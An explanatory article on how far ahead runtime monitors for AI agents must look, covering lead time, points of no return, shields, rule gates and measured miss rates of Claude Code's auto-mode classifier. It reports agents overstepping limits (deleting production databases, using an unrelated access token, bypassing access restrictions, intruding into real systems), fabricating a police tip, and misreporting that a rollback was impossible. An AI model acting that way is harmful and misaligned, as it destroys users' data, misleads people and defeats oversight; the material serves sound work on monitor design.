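# How far ahead a runtime monitor must look before intervening on an AI agent

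## Points of no return, lead time and prediction horizon

A runtime monitor is a program or person that observes an AI agent as it works and can trigger an intervention, such as blocking an action, halting the run or calling in a human. Its designer must decide how far ahead it needs to look. If the monitor waits until the last moment, it may be too late to prevent harm, but if it acts on long-range forecasts, it will sometimes stop safe work. Control engineers have long dealt with this problem in vehicles and robots, for example in automatic emergency braking, and much of their vocabulary also applies to agents that run on language models.

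### Agents, monitors and fallbacks

An AI agent is a model, now usually a large language model, that works on a task in steps and uses tools. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) describe a loop in which the agent picks an action from its available tools (opening a file, running code, sending a network request), observes the result and picks the next action. The runs they recorded were 2 to 25 steps long. Unlike a chatbot's answer, many of these actions change something outside the conversation. Kaffes points out in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong* that an agent that edits a database, sends an email or starts a card payment may make a change that nobody can undo, and hours or days may pass before anyone notices a mistake.

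*SafetyDrift* also describes a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer database, reads customer emails containing personal details, saves the material to a working file and then sends a message through an external email service. Each step looks like ordinary office work, but the sequence is a data leak because the message contains the raw customer records along with the summary.

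Monitors differ in how much of such a run they receive. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor that receives the task, the access policy, a limited view of the earlier steps and the agent's proposed next action. OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents receives everything the agent saw and did, including its written reasoning, according to *How we monitor internal coding agents*. A monitor may work with much less, such as the file and network operations that leave the agent's virtual machine.

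Dhodapkar and Pishori write that a monitor can block the action, put a warning into the agent's context, pause for human approval or suggest a safer alternative. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) describes a graduated scale of responses, from throttling and pausing through isolation to termination. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code uses a monitor of this sort. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that a classifier checks tool calls and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment, after which the agent usually finds a safer way or asks. When auto mode launched, users had to go back to approving actions by hand after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*.

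The *fallback* is whatever takes over when the monitor intervenes, such as braking, halting, re-prompting or asking a person. Halting, the obvious fallback for software, is not safe everywhere. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that causes an accident by refusing to steer a car as it approaches an obstacle at high speed. Even a controlled stop can be unsafe. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) notes that a car standing in the fast lane of a motorway is not in a safe state.

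### Where the point of no return lies

In the customer-feedback case, the first three steps do no harm by themselves. The fourth, sending the email, is the *hazard step*, the first step that would itself cause the harm. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition for its monitor. Sending the email is also an *irreversible action*, one whose effects nobody can undo. Dhodapkar and Pishori write that "you cannot unleak data or unsend an email."

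The *point of no return* is the last moment at which some available intervention can still prevent the harm. Until then, the system is in a *recoverable state*, from which the fallback can still keep it safe. For the opposite condition in robotics, the survey *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023) credits Fraichard and colleagues with the concept of an *inevitable collision state*, in which a vehicle will eventually hit an obstacle whatever path it takes. Pandya and colleagues define the safe counterpart for language-model agents as the set of all states from which at least one policy, or rule for choosing actions, keeps the agent away from failure at every later time. This is the largest possible set of recoverable states. The installed fallback may be less capable than the best possible policy, in which case fewer states are recoverable.

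The point of no return therefore depends on the available interventions as well as the agent's behaviour. If the email service waits for the monitor's verdict, the point comes just before dispatch. Suppose instead that the agent does not wait and the only safeguard is a human reviewer who needs half an hour, which is the limit within which OpenAI sends its more severe cases to human review. The point of no return then comes half an hour before the email is sent, quite possibly before the agent has started the task.

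A designer can also move the point of no return later. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) places the monitor at the edge of the agent's virtual machine. While the agent keeps working, the monitor can hold back an outgoing request or apply a file change only to a copy that no one but the agent can see. An effect then becomes irreversible when the monitor releases it, which may be well after the agent proposed it. This works for an email, because the agent usually needs only confirmation that it was sent, and a stand-in reply is enough. It doesn't work for a request to fetch a web page, because the agent cannot continue without the answer, and the monitor has to decide before the request leaves.

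The hazard step and the point of no return can also be different steps. Lin and colleagues describe an agent that locates an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public sharing link. Creating the link exposes the file, but withdrawing the link before an outsider opens it may still prevent the leak. For every unsafe run in *StepSafe*, Gu and colleagues record the first step at which the risk is visible, the step that violates the policy, and the "last preventable step", the latest one at which intervening still prevents the harm. The last preventable step may fall on the violation or after it, and is the closest match to the point of no return in work on language-model agents.

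*SafetyDrift*, by contrast, defines a "point of no return" as a state from which the probability of a violation within five steps exceeds 85%. That probability assumes nobody intervenes. An agent in such a state may still be recoverable, since a monitor can block the violating action, such as sending an email, when the agent attempts it.

### Lead time and horizon

*Lead time* is the time, or the number of steps, between the intervention and the harm it should prevent. For the intervention to succeed,

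lead time ≥ detection delay + decision delay + time the fallback needs to work.

Lead time starts at the observation that triggers the intervention, so both delays use it up. Detection delay is the time the monitor takes to recognise the danger, and decision delay is the time the monitor or a person takes to choose a response. If the agent must wait for a verdict before each action, the harm is postponed too, and the delays only slow the agent's work. A lead of zero steps is then enough to stop the email. If the agent keeps running during the delays, or if the danger is physical, every term counts toward the lead time needed.

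A car driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle illustrates the calculation. Its fallback is to brake at 5 m/s², and braking starts 0.5 s after the observation. The car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m during this delay and another 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m while braking to a standstill, for a total of 50 m. At constant speed, it would cover those 50 m in 2.5 s. The car therefore needs a lead time of 2.5 s, and the last useful moment to intervene is 2.5 s before it would hit the obstacle without braking.

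Suppose the monitor runs a simulation to check that braking will work. The simulated car spends 0.5 s at full speed and then 20 / 5 = 4 s slowing down. The simulation has to cover all 4.5 s, because a shorter one would end with the car still moving towards the obstacle. This second quantity is the *horizon*, the number of seconds or steps into the future that the monitor predicts.

People often confuse lead time with prediction horizon, which is 2 s longer in this example because a braking car covers its last 40 m at half its original speed on average. With speed *v*, deceleration *a* and delay *d*, the lead time needed is *d* + *v*/2*a*, and the horizon needed to simulate the stop is *d* + *v*/*a*. The fallback term in the condition above is therefore 2 s, because braking must start 2 s before the impact would otherwise occur, even though it lasts 4 s.

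The confusion can lead designers to choose too short a horizon or to intervene too early. A monitor with a horizon of 2.5 s that merely extends the car's present course will detect the collision only at the last moment when braking can still prevent it, with no margin for error. Its horizon is also too short to simulate the braking manoeuvre to its end. A monitor with a horizon of 4.5 s does not have to brake 4.5 s before the impact. It can repeat its simulation many times a second and let the car drive on until about 2.5 s remain.

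Work on connected cars shows how easily these quantities are confused. *Performance Analysis of C-V2I-based Automotive Collision Avoidance* (2018) studied a server that uses the mobile network to warn vehicles of coming collisions. After allowing for transmission time and 400 ms of processing, the study counts a warning as too late if the time left for evasive action is shorter than the time the vehicle needs to stop. For the car above, this test would require 4 s after the delay, although 2 s are enough for a stationary obstacle. The test errs on the safe side, but it counts some warnings as too late when they came in time.

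*ReactBench-AD* (2026), which tests whether driving models react to an object inserted into their path, illustrates the effect of a short lead time. With half a second of look-ahead, no constant braking of up to 8 m/s² could prevent the collision within a simulated 4 s in 22% of the samples in one data set and 28% in the other. The benchmark contained no such cases at longer look-ahead times. The half second corresponds to the lead time and the 4 s to the horizon. Braking at 8 m/s² without any delay avoids a stationary object half a second ahead only at speeds below 8 m/s (about 29 km/h), so slow traffic may explain why most of the half-second samples remained avoidable.

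In software, lead time and prediction horizon are usually measured in steps. Suppose an agent reads customers' messages and sends an email two steps later. A *last-moment gate*, which checks the proposed action just before execution and predicts nothing beyond it, can stop the email with a horizon of zero. To warn the agent while it is still reading the messages, a monitor must forecast at least two steps ahead.

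### What waiting gains and what it costs

A monitor can prevent the harm by intervening at any moment before the point of no return, so the designer can choose how early it acts. Waiting gives the monitor more evidence and the agent more freedom, but leaves less time and may rule out milder corrections. In *PASTABench*, a benchmark for the timing of interventions, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) want the monitor to halt the agent before the harm is irreversible, but not so early that it disrupts normal tasks.

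The case for waiting is strongest where legitimate work and the first step of an attack look the same. Hempel and colleagues describe an agent that follows a guide from the web and installs a pre-commit hook, a script that runs before each commit to a code repository. Many legitimate projects use such hooks, so a monitor that must decide at installation either breaks legitimate set-ups or lets a planted script through. *Kairos* holds the change instead. When the agent next commits, the script runs and tries to send out the user's private key, and the monitor blocks the transfer and discards the hook.

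*Kairos* reports cutting successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in material the agent reads. The agent completed 85.1% of its harmless tasks, against 82.7% with no defence. A strict version that refused every doubtful effect stopped about as many attacks, but the agent completed only 42.7% of the harmless tasks. Not all of this difference comes from waiting, since the full system also uses a language model to judge doubtful cases. But that model has more information because it decides later.

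The other reason to wait is to give the agent more freedom. Pandya and colleagues aim for a least-restrictive filter, a term from control theory for one that leaves the agent alone as long as its next action keeps the system recoverable. In the braking example, such a filter would let the car drive normally until the 2.5 s were almost used up, but it would then have to brake fully.

A monitor can intervene more gently when it has more time, and the scoring rule that Gu and colleagues use in training reflects this. Before any sign of risk, the monitor earns a point for letting the agent continue and loses one for interfering. Once the risk is visible but the policy is still intact, asking for clarification earns a full point and stopping earns half a point. At the last preventable step, only stopping earns anything. In the email case, asking whether the raw records should go to the team takes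 the user only a moment while the agent is still preparing the file. At the hazard step, the same question is no longer enough, and the monitor has to block. These scores reflect the designers' judgement of good timing and don't measure the practical consequences of stopping late.

The harm from a mistaken intervention also depends on the fallback. Hanselaar and colleagues point out that when a car's safety system detects an object that isn't there, the harsh emergency response interrupts the journey and makes the car less safe. Asking a user a needless question does less harm. An early monitor can therefore be allowed more mistaken interventions than a late one with a drastic fallback, provided its corrections are mild.

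Current language models tend to intervene too soon when used as monitors. Sun and colleagues tested sixteen models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,139 synthetic runs, each of which led to a hazard. On average, the models interrupted 46.6% of the runs before the first observable sign of risk and 0.4% too late. The best model interrupted within the right window and correctly identified the risk in only 40.7% of runs.

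Seemingly mild corrections can also do more damage than expected. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) compared matched runs with and without a monitor that intervened to try to keep agents from failing their tasks. Nearly all the harm came from interventions at steps 0 and 1, in cases where the agent would have succeeded at once if left alone. A single rollback at the start often led the agent to abandon a correct answer and begin an unnecessary search, which triggered more interventions until the monitor reached its limit. The paper proposes allowing no intervention before step 2. This rule carries little risk for agents that answer questions, as in these experiments, but an agent that can send an email as its first action would need an exception.

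## When blocking the next action is enough

A last-moment gate can stop the customer-feedback email without predicting anything, because the message has to go through the gate before it leaves. The same is true of any other harm if every harmful step goes through the monitor, the monitor recognises it, and refusing it is safe. Looking further ahead may then allow a milder correction, but it isn't needed to prevent the harm. Computer security researchers worked out which rules such a gate can enforce long before language-model agents existed. Their results also show what happens when one of those three conditions fails.

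### Rules that need memory but no prediction

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that follow a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. By definition, such a monitor has no information about future steps, but it can still enforce rules about whole sequences because it can record what the program has done. Schneider's example is a rule that forbids sending messages after reading a file. The monitor is a *security automaton*, a machine that changes state as it processes each step. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" at the first read. The second state has no transition for sending, so if the program tries to send, the monitor terminates it.

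This automaton would stop the customer-feedback leak at the email, but it would also stop the agent from emailing a harmless summary. A usable rule would refer to reading personal data and sending it outside the organisation, and someone would have to write tests that recognise both. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some buried deep in the system, and that the rule works only if its definition of "send" covers them all. A coding agent can also send data out through a web request or a push to a remote repository.

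Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only *safety properties*, rules that nothing bad ever happens. Once a run has broken such a rule, no later step can repair it, so every beginning of an acceptable run must also be acceptable, since the program might stop there. This is the formal version of the condition that refusing must be safe. A rule that a seller must deliver after receiving payment doesn't meet this condition. The monitor can keep the seller from doing anything else first, but it cannot make the seller deliver, and halting the run right after the payment leaves the customer with nothing.

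A monitor with more ways to respond can enforce more policies. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker analyse *edit automata*, monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. Such a monitor can simulate a series of actions, holding back the real ones until the series is complete and acceptable, and then release them together, much as a database commits a transaction. This would prevent a bank transfer from being only half completed. *Kairos* applies a similar idea to an agent's outgoing requests and file changes.

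A monitor cannot just pretend to run an action when the program needs a real result. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, it cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the recipient's reply and then decide to undo the sending. Their earlier report, *Edit Automata* (2003), defines a stricter standard under which the monitor must accept each valid action before it considers the next. They consider this standard right for most interactive programs, where an action has to return a value before the program can continue. Many of an agent's tool calls also have to return a value before the agent can continue, including the web requests that *Kairos* has to decide on before they are sent.

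### Events that a monitor cannot block

Schneider noticed that a monitor cannot enforce every safety property by stopping the program. For example, a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a set number of seconds is a safety property, but time keeps passing after the program stops, so the rule can still be broken. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, stopping the program is enough.

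Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), built a general theory on this exception. They divide events into those that a monitor can prevent and those that it can only observe, such as a clock tick or a system failure. One example rule forbids logging in for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce it by refusing log-ins until enough ticks have passed. Another rule requires a delivery within three time units of every request. If no delivery has come, the fourth tick breaks the rule, and the monitor can't prevent a tick. They prove that exact enforcement is possible only if the monitor can block every event that would break the rule and a computer can check the rule on any finite run. For rules in the form of a finite automaton, an algorithm can determine whether exact enforcement is possible before anyone deploys the monitor.

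If a rule fails this test, the designer can still prevent the harm by making the monitor act earlier, and can find out how much earlier by working backwards from the harm. In the example that Lin and colleagues use, an agent moves an internal file into a workspace folder and then creates a public link to it. In the diagram, dashes mark steps the monitor can block and dots mark events it can't.

```
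private --move--> in workspace --create link--> public ..outsider opens it..> leaked
```

The marking starts with "leaked", which is lost. The monitor can't block the event that leads there from "public", so "public" is lost too, although nobody has read the file yet. The monitor can block the step into "public", so the marking ends there, and the monitor has to refuse the link. It acts one event before the harm and doesn't need to predict whether an outsider will ever open the file.

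Now suppose that a nightly job outside the monitor's control publishes everything in the workspace folder.

```
private --move--> in workspace ..nightly job..> public ..outsider opens it..> leaked
```

This one unblockable event makes "in workspace" a lost state as well, so the monitor has to refuse the move. Many such moves would have done no harm, since the agent might have deleted the file before nightfall. In the delivery example, the monitor can rule out a late delivery only by refusing every request, including those the seller would have met on time. In the terms of Ligatti and colleagues, the monitor is still *sound*, because it lets no violation through, but it is no longer *transparent*, because it interferes with runs that obey the rule.

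A monitor that can also take files out of the folder can allow the move and remove the file later. It must do so before the job starts, so its designer has to account for lead time again.

### Shields and the set of recoverable states

The backward marking is a simple case of a method from game theory. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use this method to build a *shield*, which replaces any proposed action that would take the system out of the recoverable states. A variant gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. The paper treats safety as a game between the agent and its environment. In each round, the environment determines what the agent observes, and the agent chooses an action. The agent wins if the system never enters an unsafe state, whatever the environment does.

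To solve the game, a program starts with all the states that are not themselves unsafe. It removes every state where the environment can make a move after which no agent action leads back into the set, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. The remaining states, called the *winning region*, are all the recoverable states. At run time, the shield only has to check whether the proposed action leads to a state in that region.

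Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and 0 to 1 litre a second flows out. After each switch, the valve must keep its setting for three seconds. The shield computed for this tank forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. In the worst case, three seconds of inflow would raise the level from 93 to 99, which is still safe, but from 94 it would reach 100.

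A gate that checks only whether the tank could overflow in the next second would allow the valve to open at 97, because the level could rise to no more than 99. The valve would then have to stay open for another two seconds, and the level could pass 100 with no permitted way to stop it. The shield also checks only one step, but it prevents the overflow because it checks whether that step leads to a recoverable state, and the set of recoverable states was computed beforehand by looking further ahead.

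The same applies to another example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car heading for a cliff. The recoverable set excludes every combination of speed and position from which the brakes can't stop the car in time. A one-step check at the edge of that set therefore makes the car slow down long before it reaches the cliff.

A shield of this kind also leaves the agent as much freedom as the model allows. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) attributes this to the most permissive winning strategy. Where one exists, the shield allows exactly the actions that the strategy allows. However, the model assumes worst-case behavior from the environment, so at a level of 95 the shield keeps the valve shut even if someone is drawing water and the tank would not overflow. The guarantee also depends on the model being right. If the environment does something that the model rules out, the method counts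 the game as won for the agent, and the guarantee no longer holds from then on.

The tank's game has 602 states. According to *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023), the computation needed to build and solve such a game grows in proportion to the number of states, but each variable in the model multiplies that number. For an agent with a command line, an email account and access to the web, nobody has a finite model that covers everything its actions could cause. Robotics partly avoids this problem by simulating a fallback before each action instead of computing the whole set. Most gates for language-model agents rely on rules or a classifier rather than the set.

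### Hand-written rules in AgentSpec

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a small language for writing such rules. Each rule names a triggering event, one or more conditions to check, and a response. The response can be to stop the agent, ask the user, have the language model reconsider, or carry out a predefined action. The software hooks into the agent's loop and can check a rule before an action, after its result returns, or when the agent finishes.

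In one test, a household robot is told to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. It finds the mug, fills it, picks it up and finds the laptop without doing any damage. Before it pours, a rule checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants, and stops the robot because a laptop isn't on the list. A last-moment gate is ideal here because the pouring has to pass it, a short list is enough to recognise the danger, and the robot can safely stand still with a full mug.

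With the rules switched on, the robot carried out none of the dangerous tasks in ten hazard categories. Without the rules, it carried out up to 79% of these tasks, depending on the category. Its success rate on harmless tasks fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. Wang and colleagues also report that the rules intercepted more than 90% of unsafe executions by agents that write and run code.

The researchers wrote these rules from the test set's own descriptions of the risks, so the results show how well a gate works when someone has foreseen the danger. They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from a few examples, then tested those rules on new cases. The o1 rules caught 87% of the risky code and 71% of the household hazards, and they kept a self-driving car from breaking the law in five of eight scenarios.

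Driving also shows the limits of a rule that waits for a visible sign of danger. One AgentSpec rule takes effect when the vehicle ahead is less than 10 m away. With the braking figures from the earlier example (5 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 s), a car that first reacts 10 m from a standing vehicle can stop in time only below about 28 km/h. The rule leaves braking to the driving software and only increases the following and stopping distances it uses, so at higher speeds safety depends on how far ahead that software plans. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) objects more generally that a rule against collisions leaves little room to intervene once a collision is unavoidable.

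### Where the conditions fail for language-model agents

To catch harm done through a series of steps that each look harmless, a last-moment gate needs a record of the earlier steps, and a longer prediction horizon is no substitute for it. Such harm is the usual objection to these gates. Lin and colleagues raise it with their example of the shared file, and the data leak in *SafetyDrift* has the same form. But both cases end in a decisive step, which a gate with that record could recognise, as Schneider's automaton does.

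Two kinds of gradual harm are more difficult. In the first, no single step is decisive, as when an agent sends out a customer list one name at a time. A gate can count the names, but someone has to decide how many are too many. In the second, the decisive step never passes the gate because somebody else takes it. If an agent writes a harmful script into a project and a colleague's computer runs it the next morning, the monitor can at most observe the run. By the backward marking, it would have had to stop the agent from writing the script.

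Some effects continue after the agent has stopped. In an example from *ProbGuard*, a household agent puts water on to boil and then leaves the kitchen to fetch a parcel. The safety rule is that it must not stay away for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The passage of time breaks this rule, rather than any single action, and halting the agent at the front door makes matters worse. Someone has to switch off the stove, or the agent has to go back. The same problem can arise in software. Anthropic reports that Claude, in a long session inside the company, tried to queue deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The gate stopped the commands before they ran. If they had entered the queue, halting Claude might not have removed them.

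Refusing an action can also be dangerous, as when a car won't steer around an obstacle or stops in the fast lane. A gate for such a system needs a safe action to replace the one it refuses, and whether the replacement is safe depends on what happens over the following seconds. The problem is milder in office software, where stopping an agent after it has deleted the old version of a database but before it has installed the new one leaves neither version in place.

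### How often deployed gates misjudge a step

Even when the other conditions hold, the gate has to recognise the harmful step. The best public figures on this come from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which explains that actions pass through up to three tiers. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads, run without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review and reverse them later. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere, goes to a classifier.

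At launch, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the calls. Anthropic left out the explanations so the agent couldn't use them to get an action approved, and the results because they may contain hostile instructions. A quick first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a second stage reasons about whatever the first flags.

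| Test set | Error | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 0.4% is a rate per action, whereas the false positive rate used here is per run. If the errors were independent, a safe run of 100 calls would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one mistaken block. This is tolerable because the agent usually only has to retry after a mistaken block. The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

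Looking further ahead would not have helped with most of these misses. In the majority of those that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, for example that a command would overwrite a repository's history, but wrongly treated the user's words as permission. A user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to have the history overwritten.

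Anthropic has since improved the gate mainly by giving it more information about the present. By August 2026 the classifier also received the state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work, and it checked whether an upload's destination was public or private. The classifier is now meant never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside, even with permission. In tests with attacks designed by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In another test, the gate blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands, while people reviewing the same commands by hand stopped 13.6%.

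Anthropic also commissioned a test of hostile instructions planted in web pages and other material. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But recent Claude models without the gate had given in to only 0.09% of attacks, so the gate could have made little difference. The comparison with OpenAI's coding agent Codex is more informative about gates, because Codex's own review mode reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%.

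An outside stress test produced much worse figures for auto mode. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the test, which used 128 scenarios that varied, among other things, how many objects a task could affect and how risky the environment was. The gate missed 115 of 142 actions (81%) that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 20% of the legitimate ones. The scenarios were meant to be difficult, so these rates don't apply to everyday use.

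The classifier missed 64 of the 91 actions it received (70.3%). The other 51 missed actions belonged to the tiers that run without a check, so a better classifier would not have stopped any of them.

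## How much time an intervention needs

The delays of a monitor and of whoever responds to it use up lead time only when the harm can happen during those delays, as with a moving car or an agent that keeps working during the review. Researchers have measured such delays in aviation and driving, and recent incidents give an early indication of how long they are for AI agents.

### Automatic recovery in fighter aircraft

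The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and hands control back to the pilot. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains why earlier systems that only warned the pilot were not enough. A warning doesn't help a pilot who is disoriented or has lost consciousness under high acceleration, and even an alert pilot may misread it or make the wrong manoeuvre.

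An automatic system can also act much later than a warning system. Its recovery manoeuvre is a 5 g pull-up with the wings level. Suppose the aircraft is diving at 30° and 200 m/s (720 km/h), losing 100 m of height every second. At 5 g it follows a curve with a radius of about 1,000 m and loses another 134 m before it flies level. If the wings are already level and the full 5 g is available at once, the point of no return comes about 1.3 s before impact. The pull-up takes about 2.6 s, so the horizon needed to simulate it is longer than the lead time, as in the braking example. A pilot who took two seconds to react would need a warning 3.3 s before impact, at a height of 330 m.

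Intervening that early could interrupt pilots who are flying low on purpose. The designers ranked three principles in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the collision. Avoiding the collision comes last because pilots can switch the system off, which would leave them without its protection. A pilot quoted by Aviation Today (2018) said, "It won't take over early from the pilot."

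To find out how early was too early, the developers had pilots fly towards terrain and start the recovery by hand at their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The *nuisance budget*, as the developers call it, is the time between the earliest recovery that pilots don't consider a nuisance and the latest one that would still clear the ground. Earlier projects had used height above the ground as the threshold, but Lyons and colleagues report that a time limit holds for all aircraft, because the recovery manoeuvre already reflects what each aircraft can do.

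People don't always prefer a milder intervention. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that pilots may regard a gentle recovery as unnecessary, since they could have pulled up more sharply themselves. A gentle recovery must also start sooner. A fighter pilot would rather have a late, hard pull-up, though an office agent's user may well prefer an early question to a late block.

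The system was designed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crashes that had happened in the past. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, whose trust in the system depended above all on the absence of false alarms. The interviews don't show how often the system intervenes needlessly in daily service. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an evaluation of a NASA version for small aircraft, examined both sides of the trade-off, "protection" (the ability to prevent crashes) and "nuisance" (inappropriate interventions).

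### Alerts for airline pilots

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tells the crew when to climb or descend. The crew still flies the aircraft, so the alerts come much earlier. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration, a "traffic advisory" comes 20 to 48 s before the two aircraft would be closest, and a "resolution advisory", the instruction to climb or descend, comes 15 to 35 s before. At the longest settings, the crew has 13 s between the two advisories.

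The first alert helps the crew find the other aircraft by eye and prepares them for the second alert. They must not manoeuvre in response to the first. TCAS can give the first alert on weaker evidence because a false one takes some of the crew's attention but doesn't change the flight path. A monitor for an AI agent could be built the same way, so that it first calls a reviewer to the screen and later stops the agent.

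Detection also takes time. According to an FAA booklet hosted by the aviation safety site SKYbrary, TCAS queries a distant aircraft once every five seconds and switches to once a second as the aircraft approaches the range where an alert may be needed. This keeps the detection delay short for close aircraft while limiting how often the system queries distant ones.

TCAS allows the pilot five seconds to begin the manoeuvre. Suppose the second alert comes 15 s before closest approach, and the pilot accelerates upwards from level flight at a quarter of a g until the aircraft is climbing at 7.6 m/s (1,500 feet per minute). The aircraft gains about 64 m by closest approach if the pilot takes five seconds to respond, but only 26 m if the pilot takes ten. According to FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a delayed response can significantly reduce the protection or cancel it. The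 reasons the guidance lists for hesitation include the crew's instructions from air traffic control and fear of later scrutiny.

### Drivers who have to retake control

Drivers of automated cars vary much more in how quickly they respond. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* and found an average of 2.7 s between the request to take over and the driver's first action. The averages of individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 s. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), 26 drivers who were under no time pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 s to take over.

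If an average driver had to brake instead of the automatic system, the car in the braking example would need a lead time of 4.7 s instead of 2.5 s. Many drivers take longer, so a designer can't rely on the average. United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, normally requires the car to wait at least ten seconds for the driver before it begins to stop by itself. The automation has to keep driving safely during that time. Because it can still brake for an urgent danger, the human's delay doesn't add to the lead time needed.

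### How quickly AI agents have caused damage

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent made by Replit had deleted his production database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. By his account, it had overwritten code and invented data in the days before. Those signs came early enough for a person to restrict the agent's access, but they didn't show that it would delete the database. The deletion took only a command. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

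In April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of the software company PocketOS, reported an even faster case, in which a coding agent deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. The agent had used an access token from an unrelated file to send a single request to the hosting company, Railway. A human watching the screen could hardly have read the request and reacted in time, but a last-moment gate could have held the request for as long as necessary.

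Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes agents that exploited software flaws, submitted sensitive forms and bypassed access restrictions on real websites. In one automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model found a page about an unsolved murder and wrote that it had seen "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the perpetrator. The model then submitted the form.

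The harmful text was visible before submission, so a gate at that step didn't need to predict anything, but it did need a suitable rule. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, among other things, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. A gate that enforced only those instructions would probably have let the tip through.

Nobody at Anthropic noticed the false tip for ten weeks, according to the dates in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), and the police learned of it only from the company. An earlier incident took even longer to find. During a security test, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to another organisation's real systems, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The model had been told that it was in a simulation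 without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

| | False police tip | Intrusion during a security test |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 18 July 2026, 11:27 p.m. | January 2026 |
| Discovery by Anthropic | 28 September 2026 | August 2026 |
| Notice to those affected | 7 or 8 October 2026 (accounts differ) | by 9 September 2026 |
| Anthropic's public report | 9 October 2026 | 9 September 2026 |
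| Time from action to discovery | 72 days | about seven months |

The police tip did little damage because the website marked it as spam, for reasons officials didn't explain, and never forwarded it to investigators. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department form, but the department processed none of them. In both cases the agent couldn't undo the submission, but the more serious harm would have come only if an official had acted on it. The recipients' procedures delayed the point of no return, though nobody at Anthropic had planned this.

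### Review before, during and after the work

*Blocking review* makes the agent wait for a verdict before each action. A classifier that takes two seconds per action adds 3 minutes and 20 seconds to a run of 100 actions, and a person who takes 20 seconds per action adds about 33 minutes. Most systems therefore either automate blocking review or apply it to only a small share of actions.

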